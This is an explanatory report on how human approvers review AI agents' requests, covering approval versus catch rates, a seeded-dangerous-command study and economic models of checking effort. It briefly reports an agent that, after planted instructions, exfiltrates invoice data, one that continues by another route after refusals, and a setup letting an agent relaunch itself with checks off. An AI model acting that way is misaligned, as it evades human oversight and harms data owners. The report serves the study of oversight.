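# Incentives on human approvers in commercial AI agent deployments

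## Approving an agent's request and what counts as scrutiny

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or send payments. Companies that sell or use agents often require them to pause before some actions and continue only if a person, the approver, consents. An approval request is anything the approver must answer with a yes or a no, from a single command to a finished piece of work.

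Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 stop to ask a person while the agent is running. The pause helps only if the approver examines the requests and refuses the bad ones. Examining requests takes time and effort, and the benefit may go largely to someone else. How carefully approvers look may therefore depend on their incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties attached to what they do, such as an output target or blame for a mistake. Few researchers have yet studied the incentives of people who approve AI agents' actions, so much of the evidence comes from approvers in older trades, such as loan officers and patent examiners.

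### From the agent to a yes or a no

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then issues a call to its email tool to send that file to the auditor.

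In a typical product, the software around the AI model checks such a call against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. Here the approver reads a short description of the action and finds nothing odd, because the agent may use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. If the approver consents, the raw rows leave the company, but after a refusal the agent may look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of people who work with agents, includes one developer's account of an agent that stopped asking after several refusals and carried on by a different route.

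A permission prompt is a request about a single action, and it was the most common form of request in the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed. Many prompts offer options beyond yes and no, often including one that also approves later requests of the same type. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt for a command can include an option to approve it and have a second AI model review later requests in the user's place. By November 2026, this automated review had become the usual starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so users who want to answer routine prompts themselves generally have to switch to manual mode.

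Some agents read files and write a plan of the changes they would make, then wait for the approver to accept it before editing anything. One approval can then cover work that would otherwise have produced dozens of prompts, although Claude Code also lets the approver accept the plan and still check each edit.

At the end of the job, the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code for review before anyone merges it into the main version. The approver sees the old and new code side by side. According to *Review output from Copilot*, the code-hosting company GitHub's guidance for users of its own coding agent, if a project requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked for the work must give one. Since September 2026, an AI reviewer can also supply an approval that counts if administrators switch the feature on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code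 review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Outside software development, the request is often a case in a queue. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the process. The agent's workflow pauses and sends a message to a separate approval application, where a reviewer opens the case and answers. The workflow then continues or stops, depending on the answer. If nobody answers within a set time, the case passes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system blocks the action. In AWS's public benefits example, an agent gathers the evidence and drafts a decision on food assistance. Routine renewals can go through without human review if the household's income has not changed and the agent's confidence score is at least 0.9. A change in income sends the case to a human reviewer.

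### Who approves, and what they want

Permission prompts and plans usually go to the user who set the agent its task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this person is both pursuing a goal with the agent and judging whether each step is safe. The user wants the task finished, and every prompt delays it. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something," one developer complained to Salerno and colleagues. But the files and data at risk are often the user's own, so the user also has a reason to look at what they are approving.

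By contrast, a colleague who signs off a pull request from someone else's agent may not care whether the task gets done. GitHub's rule requires a second person's approval, much as maker-checker does in banking, where one employee enters a transaction and another must authorise it. Reading the code takes time from the colleague's own work, and refusing means another round of discussion with a teammate, while approving quickly does the teammate a small favour. A bad change harms the whole team, perhaps months later.

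Some approvers are reviewers paid to clear a queue of cases. They did not start the task and may never meet the person it affects. They want to keep up with the queue and stay in good standing with their employer, who decides what good standing means. A company can change these reviewers' rewards and penalties more easily than those of any other approver.

The same person can be in more than one of these positions in a day, for example by answering prompts from their own agent and later reviewing a teammate's pull request. The positions still need separate treatment, because a measure that works on one may do nothing for another. A bonus for speed could change how a paid reviewer works but may do little to a user with a deadline, who already wants speed.

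### Why the approval rate cannot measure scrutiny

Scrutiny is examination that makes an approver more likely to refuse a bad request than a good one. A request is bad if the people the approver acts for would have refused it had they known what it would do. Because this definition is based on results, reading a request for a long time does not count as scrutiny if the approver refuses good and bad requests equally often.

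An approver's scrutiny can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests the approver refuses, together with the share of good requests the approver refuses. Both are needed because someone who refused every request would have a perfect catch rate and be useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported both when they asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary short prompt refused 45% of the bad requests and 8% of the good ones. Others saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. They scrutinized the requests more, refusing 67.5% of the bad ones but also 12.5% of the good ones.

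Companies more often have the approval rate, the share of all requests that get a yes. Any log of decisions yields it, whereas the catch rate requires someone to know which requests were bad. The approval rate depends on three quantities at once. If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good requests that the approver refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

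When bad requests are rare, *b* is small and the catch rate hardly affects the result. Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and that the approver says yes to 97% of everything, which is the rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives for permission prompts. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are bad and the approver refuses 300. Very different approvers fit those totals:

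| Approver | Catch rate | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90 | 210 (2.1% of good requests) | 10 |
| Mostly inattentive | 14% | 14 | 286 (2.9%) | 86 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3 | 297 (3.0%) | 97 |

The careful approver lets through 10 bad requests and the inattentive one 86, yet their approval rates are identical, so approval rates alone cannot distinguish them. An approver could catch anywhere from none to all of the bad requests and still have a 97% approval rate, as long as they refused between about 2% and 3% of the good ones.

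The approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate only when bad requests outnumber refusals, because some bad requests must then have been approved. If 5% of requests are bad and only 3% are refused, the catch rate cannot exceed 60%. But a company can calculate this limit only if it knows how common bad requests are, and it usually knows that no better than it knows the catch rate.

A falling approval rate is just as hard for a manager to interpret. If 1% of requests were bad, the refusal rates that Hossain and colleagues measured would give an approval rate of about 91% with the short prompt and 87% with the full log. Only about 0.2 points of that roughly four-point drop would come from catching more bad requests, and the rest would come from refusing more good ones.

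Anthropic writes that a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through reflexively. They may well do so, but a careful approver would have the same rate if nearly all the requests were fine. The 13.6% catch rate, which Anthropic measured separately, is better evidence because it is close to the inattentive approver's rate in the table.

### Incentives and other reasons for a careless yes

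A low catch rate has several possible causes, and changing rewards would fix only some of them. A useful test is to imagine that the rewards and penalties change while everything else, including the screen, the time available and the number of requests, stays the same. If the approver would then act differently, incentives are at least part of the problem.

Stronger incentives often cannot make up for missing information. An approver who sees only that report.csv is going to the auditor cannot tell that it holds raw invoice rows. A large bonus for catching bad requests would make that approver more suspicious of every attachment, including harmless ones. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% among volunteers who saw a short prompt to 32.5% among those who saw the full log. Neither group had pay at stake, so incentives are an unlikely explanation for the gap.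 The study had only 20 people per display, and bad requests were far more common than in most real work, so it is better evidence that the full log reduces unsafe approvals than of how much it reduces them.

The same problem occurs in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Incentives matter when the information is available but takes effort to reach. An approver who could open the script but doesn't bother might well open it for a reward.

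Fatigue from repetition is a decline in attention as similar requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes people who stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all much alike and "stopped caring". A reward might make such a person more attentive for a while, but it would probably not keep anyone alert through the two-hundredth prompt of the day. Fewer prompts or a rest might help more.

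What people call fatigue is sometimes a choice. In 80 of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let actions through automatically, which many products allow through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". The paper links this to decision fatigue, but it also says that these users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. They are trading safety for time, and their choice could change if the risk or the time required changed. Another interviewee of Salerno and colleagues, with three hours left to deliver, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. This looks much more like an incentive problem than tiredness. Surveys seldom separate the two. In one, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's account of its reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload".

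Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from approval fatigue and from the volume of material an approver would have to read. It can affect a fresh, well-informed approver on the first request of the day. It is easy to confuse with a reasonable decision to save time, since someone who has watched an agent get a hundred tasks right may skip the next check because it no longer seems worthwhile. One way to tell the two apart would be to give approvers identical requests, half under the agent's name and half under the name of a colleague with an equally good record. If they approved more bad requests under the agent's name, that would suggest bias.

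A time limit set by an employer can act as a constraint on reviewers or as an incentive, and many limits do some of both. In the experiment of Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 39 seconds with the full log. Suppose an employer allows 20 seconds a case. If the case disappears from the screen when the time is up, most reviewers could not finish the log whatever bonus they were offered, so the limit is a constraint. If the case stays open but slow reviewers lose pay, the limit is an incentive, and removing the penalty would encourage them to read on. Even a limit that is purely a constraint for the reviewer can result from the employer's own incentives, since employers usually set such limits to save money.

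## What users of coding agents approve and what they miss

Most published figures on how people answer a coding agent's requests concern Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported a figure of 97%, and also that users refused 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because many users had arranged to see fewer of them.

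### Users who stop the prompts

An allow-rule lets a type of command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A rule can be as narrow as a single code-formatting tool, but many were much broader. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind permits nearly as much as the first, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly half had a very broad rule, or only of those who had written a rule, which would mean about a quarter did.

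A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI found similar habits among internal users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with its checks switched off, without asking anyone.

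The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt. If a user allows every Python command in advance, none of those commands count towards the rate, and neither do actions in sessions without prompts. The share of all an agent's actions that a person refuses must therefore be well below 3%.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer answered those requests instead and refused seven, or about 1%. That suggests bad requests were rare, although the reviewer missed about a tenth of the test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI has not published a refusal rate for its human approvers.

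### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Researchers can measure a catch rate by placing known bad cases, called seeded errors, among real ones. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company. Anthropic describes them as developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest.

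Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the rest. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubts are about the study's design.

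Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as real users do, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one, which would show some scrutiny, but not much.

The testers also had no codebase of their own at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects, which suggests that people take more care when they have more to lose. Real users may therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Pay could also have affected the result, since testers on a flat fee gain by finishing early and those paid by the hour do not, but Anthropic does not say how it paid them.

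Other features of the study could have made the catch rate too high. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real use may look ordinary, such as a request to send an email with report.csv attached. People who know they are being evaluated often try harder. But they may also assume that the organisers have made the environment safe, in which case approving an alarming command is not especially reckless.

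Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the 13.6% figure when it announced that automated review would replace prompts as the default on several of its plans, and the announcement does not list the commands the testers saw. The comparison was also with typical users, and in March Anthropic had conceded that automated review was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

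Experiments by other researchers have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny each of 18 actions by an agent handling email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw a short prompt, caught 45%.

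Those participants had nothing of their own at stake either, so a lack of personal risk cannot by itself explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. A more likely reason is that Anthropic's testers saw fewer bad requests. They met only one in a whole session, while bad requests made up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' study. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions and had only 18 decisions to make. Ordinary coding work is closer to Anthropic's set-up on all these points, which makes Anthropic's low figure more plausible despite the company's interest in it.

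### Whether testers got worse as they went on

Anthropic reports that testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely higher than the rate at which real users refuse prompts of any kind.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this result compares testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late, and does not directly measure anyone tiring. The comparison isolates the effect of the number of prompts only if the command's position was random, and Anthropic does not say that it was.

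Even placing the command at a random position might not have made the early and late groups comparable. A tester could see the command after 50 prompts only if the session produced that many. Testers who approved quickly probably got through more prompts, and some tasks need more commands than others. The late group may therefore have contained people who were less careful from the start. Based on the published description, the decline is an observed difference between testers, not a randomised result.

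Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, it would account for few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates an approver who tires. The simulated approver catches every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Anthropic's testers showed a different pattern, starting out below that 20%. In the simulation, sending every action to the approver let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. With an approver who stayed reliable for 25 reviews, for example, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the approver saw everything, compared with 42% at the best setting. Turan assumed the shape of the decline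 and calls for a study to measure it in people.

Fatigue could still explain the poor start if it builds up over months. Testers who used coding agents in their own jobs may have arrived with a habit of clicking yes. Comparing early and late prompts within one session would not reveal such a habit.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10, separately for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 stood for damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

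Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for sessions with automated review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag one kind of session more readily than the other. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automated ones, and 63 of each involved serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged the 63 harmful manual sessions and 937 harmless ones, the manual figure would be 6.3%. If it flagged the 63 harmful automated sessions and 2,562 harmless ones, the automated figure would be 2.4%, even though the real rate of harm was the same. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind took place or how many it flagged.

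Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users who followed that advice would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group, so any mistake in that group would be more likely to reach level 7.

A harmful action in a manual session was not necessarily approved at a prompt. Broad allow-rules apply in manual mode, so a user with a rule allowing Python commands might never have seen the request. The comparison supports the conclusion that serious harm still occurs when a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions. It cannot show how much of that harm came from careless approval, or whether changing modes would have prevented it.

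### New and experienced users

Anthropic's data from early 2026 suggest that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message) compared with 5% for new users, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

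Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be a sensible use of their attention, but stepping in helps only if they do it before the damage is done, and an agent can delete a database before they notice.

The trend also has simpler explanations. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted more automation from the start but taken a while to set it up. People who disliked or distrusted the agent had also probably quit long before 750 sessions, so those who got that far are unusual.

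### Why users refuse plans more often than commands

People could refuse 39% of plans and 3% of prompts while checking both equally carefully, so the difference does not establish that they examine plans but approve commands without looking. If 40% of plans were unsatisfactory, an approver who caught 90% of those and refused 5% of the good ones would refuse 39% overall. The careful approver described earlier, who refused 3% of prompts when 1% were bad, also caught 90% of the bad ones.

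Plans may well be unsatisfactory that often, since users can refuse one that doesn't address their request, takes a clumsy approach or leaves out a step, even if nothing in it is dangerous. The testers' low catch rate is much better evidence that people scrutinize commands poorly, and Anthropic has published no similar test for plans.

Users may not examine larger decisions closely. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But analysts who reached their own view first would have had less reason to follow a randomly assigned preference.

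If users do scrutinize plans more than commands, one possible reason is fatigue, since command prompts arrive by the dozen or the hundred, while a plan may come once per task. Incentives may also contribute, because a user who refuses a plan can say what to change and get better work. Refusing a command usually just delays the task, with no benefit to the user if the command was harmless.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives the incentive explanation some support. It found that 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% did so because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.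 The difference was not statistically significant.

Reviewing unfamiliar code was also among the tasks that these developers most often rated as very demanding, yet they don't seem to have cut back on it, so tiredness alone may not explain what they skipped. They seem to keep up the work that improves the product and neglect to check commands whose effects may never appear in the code. However, developers may step in more often over misunderstood tasks than over attempted destructive actions because the misunderstandings are more common.

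Two other results are harder to reconcile with a simple account of incentives, in which fear of a bad outcome makes people more careful. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. And 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually, but this second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it cannot establish why they approved.

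Fatigue does not easily explain the low catch rate early in sessions. In Yan's study, an automated reviewer also handled the routine actions for one group of 44 people, leaving them 10 prompts to answer instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 59.6% in the group that answered every prompt. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a working day with hundreds.

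Experiments could separate the two explanations by changing the number of prompts and the consequences of a refusal independently:

| Change to the experiment | Expected catch rate if fatigue is the cause | Expected catch rate if incentives are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Place the dangerous command at random in sessions of equal length | High at first, then falling | Low from the first prompt |
| Halve the number of prompts | Rises | Changes little |
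| Have the agent carry on at once by a safe route after a refusal | Changes little | Rises |
| Pay testers for each dangerous command they refuse | Rises early on, but still falls later | Rises throughout |

Each version would also need to record refusals of harmless commands.

Anthropic could check its existing records to see whether users refuse fewer plans after answering many prompts on the same day. General tiredness should lower the refusal rate for plans too, but the rate should stay steady if users refuse plans because doing so gets them better work. A steady rate would not rule out a narrower kind of fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts that look alike but remain alert to anything else.

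## Why checking pays the approver less as agents make fewer errors

Even an alert, well-informed approver may have good reason not to examine a request. Examining one takes effort every time but helps only when the request is bad and the approver notices. As agents make fewer errors, the effort stays the same and the benefit comes less often. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of this problem, and some imply that a company can do better with a less reliable AI system.

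### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose an approver weighs only their own gains and losses. They will check a request when

chance the request is bad × chance a check reveals it × approver's gain from the catch > cost of checking

The gain is how much better off the approver is if they refuse a bad request than if they let it through. It includes any praise or bonus for the refusal and any blame, loss or extra work they avoid. If nobody would notice the refusal or trace the harm back to the approver, the gain is close to zero. The inequality leaves out the downside of refusing good requests by mistake, which makes checking even less attractive.

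An approver might spend $2 worth of effort on a check that reveals half of bad requests. If one request in 1,000 is bad, each check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching a bad request, so the approver needs $4,000 at stake for checking to break even. If one in 10,000 is bad, the approver needs $40,000 at stake. Few employees stand to gain or lose that much from a single approval decision.

The company's loss may be much larger. If a bad request would cost it $50,000, each check saves it $25 on average at the higher error rate and $2.50 at the lower one. Both exceed $2, so the company wants the check either way. For an approver with $500 at stake, the same checks are worth 25 cents and 2.5 cents.

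The approver and the company sometimes want the same thing. That approver would check without encouragement if more than one request in 125 were bad. If fewer than one in 12,500 were bad, the company wouldn't want the check either, because it would cost more than it saved. Some of the decline in checking as agents improve is therefore sensible. The problem is the wide range between those two rates, where the company wants the check but the approver has too little reason to do it.

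Approvers act on their estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI system's capability and set their effort accordingly. Approvers are likely to misjudge the error rate when errors are rare. Someone who answers 100 requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is bad, gets a bad one about once every 100 working days and may not notice it.

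### The human-AI contracting paradox

A company could try to keep approvers checking carefully by paying them more for good results. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. A reliable AI checked by a person might give the best result, but according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, the pay needed to keep that person vigilant can rise so steeply that a rational company chooses something else. It may delay adopting the AI, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or pick a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

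Motivating an approver to check costs a company more as agents make fewer errors. A company that pays for correct results is mostly paying for the AI's work, so an approver who never checks still collects nearly the whole reward. Only the small part that depends on checking gives them a reason to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises what the worker can earn beyond compensation for their effort.

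### What it costs to pay for accuracy

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calculates how fast the cost grows. Workers in its model correct an AI's outputs, such as data labels, instead of approving or refusing requests, but in both cases an error goes through unless someone looks for it. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, at a personal cost *c*(*e*), and finds and corrects an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is therefore wrong with probability *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)). The company can see whether outputs are correct but not how much effort the worker made, and it cannot pay less than zero.

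The simplest scheme pays a reward *R* for each correct output. A little more effort raises the chance of a correct output by *p* times the improvement in detection, so the worker adds effort until

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

where the marks denote rates of change. If detection equals effort, so that *q*(*e*) = *e*, and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, this simplifies to *e* = *pR*. Effort of 0.5, which catches half the errors, then requires a reward of 0.5/*p*:

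| AI's error probability | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Average pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 500 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 5 | 999,500 |

In the same units, this effort costs the worker only 0.125 per output. If full attention to one output costs the worker $2, one unit is $4 and the reward in the bottom row is $2,000 per correct output. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the cost per output rises about tenfold and the cost per caught error rises about a hundredfold.

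Yin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. Whenever pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers care only about their average payoff, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Checking a random sample of the outputs doesn't avoid the problem.

Expected pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero under any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct, including bonuses for passing a threshold and pay for agreeing with other workers. The guaranteed minimum growth is much slower, however. For workers who care only about their average payoff, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*p*, which rises by half when *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The proof uses the fact that effort changes accuracy less as the AI improves. Pay must therefore respond more steeply to accuracy as accuracy nears 100%, and adding up those increases gives the logarithm.

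The general proof assumes a single pay rule that must work at every error rate. A company that knew the error rate could do better by rewarding long runs without a mistake. With the formulas above and *p* = 0.01, a bonus of about 82 for 100 correct outputs in a row would also produce effort of 0.5. The worker would earn it about 61% of the time, so average pay would be about 0.5 per output instead of 49.75. With *p* = 0.001 and runs of 1,000, average pay per output would still be about 0.5. But the company would have to find out whether every output in the run was correct, and if it could do that cheaply, it would have little need for the worker.

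Fines would also avoid this result, because both theorems assume that pay cannot be negative. At *p* = 0.01, a company could pay 0.375 per output and deduct 50 for each wrong one. The worker would again choose effort of 0.5 and earn 0.125 on average, just enough to make up for that effort. At *p* = 0.001, the same base pay would be enough, but the fine for each missed error would have to be 500, or $2,000 in the example above. Dismissal or legal liability could act as a fine of that size if the approver actually bore it.

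### Why a more accurate person may still defer

Some approvers could do the agent's work themselves. A benefits officer who receives an agent's draft decision, for example, can accept it or work through the case from the start. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. A correct decision earns the person a reward *γ*, a wrong one costs a penalty *β*, and working the case out takes effort worth *λ*. If *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

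*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Suppose the reward is 8, the penalty 6 and the effort 2.5. The last term is then about 0.18, so someone who is right 75% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 58% of the time. This person is unbiased and knows both accuracy rates, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Making the reward and penalty ten times larger would shrink the gap to under two percentage points, but it disappears only when the effort is zero.

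*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of handing the task to the AI and then checking its output. Whether to start checking depends on much the same inequality as before, but the worker gains less from catching an error because they then have to redo the task. An approver who refuses an agent's command may likewise have to find another way to get the job done.

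In this model, a worker either does the task by hand or hands it over completely, so a slight improvement in the AI can change behaviour abruptly. With the paper's illustrative figures, which the previous example also used, a worker who is poor at spotting errors does the task by hand if the AI is right 57% of the time, but hands it over without checking if the AI is right 58% of the time. This slight improvement in the AI lowers the share of correct results from 75% to 58%.

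Someone better at spotting errors would hand the task to the AI and check its work. For one such worker, the formulas imply that checking catches 58% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time, 21% when it is right 90% of the time, and none above about 94%. Less checking doesn't have to mean worse results, though. As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, the share of correct final results rises from 80% to 92%, because there are fewer errors to catch.

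Huang and colleagues also show that the AI cannot leave the company worse off if the worker and the company share the same gains, losses and costs, because a worker who would do better without the AI can work by hand. The damage in their model comes entirely from the difference between the worker's and the company's stakes.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases and took about 173 seconds per case. With the AI, those figures fell to 39.5% and about 117 seconds. The AI by itself matched the experts in 36.8% of cases. The results fit the idea of trading accuracy for time, but the clinician's accuracy differed by only two cases, and Huang and colleagues do not present this as a test of their model.

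People don't always defer this readily. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and others, in which the AI outperformed about three-quarters of them. Radiologists with access to the AI did no better on average than those without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the same underweighting in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, but also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The drop in effort matters more for approvals, because an approver who barely looks has no view of their own to weigh against the agent's.

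### The case for a less reliable AI

If checking is worth the effort only when errors are common enough, a company might get better results from an AI that makes more of them. The Stanford economist Susan Athey and colleagues at the University of Toronto reached this conclusion in a model of how organisations divide decisions between people and AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains that people who correct an AI's mistakes work best with one that is wrong often enough to keep them alert. Improving the AI can hurt the company if they respond by making less effort. Athey's model also suggests that leaving a decision to a person can be worthwhile even when the AI would decide better, because having the final say gives people a reason to be attentive.

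The checking inequality also implies that more bad requests can get through with a better agent, but only over a narrow range. An approver with $4,000 at stake, whose checks cost $2 and reveal half of bad requests, will check only if more than one request in 1,000 is bad. If an agent makes nine bad requests in 10,000, the approver checks nothing and all nine get through. If a worse agent makes 11, the approver checks everything and only about five or six get through. But if an agent makes 30, about 15 get through despite the checks, so the company would be safer with the first agent and no checking.

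If approvers catch half of bad requests when they check, a worse agent improves safety only if it makes fewer than twice as many bad requests as the better one. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it could make only about 16% more. To deliberately choose an agent in that range, a company would have to know its approvers' catch rate and personal stakes very accurately. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which would give approvers more to find without adding real ones.

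A field experiment suggests that a more accurate AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He could score their judgments against results from an international skills survey, and he paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate it was.

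Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% system. They were also more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on a simple measure of right and wrong decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that extra effort helps only people who can improve on the AI's answer.

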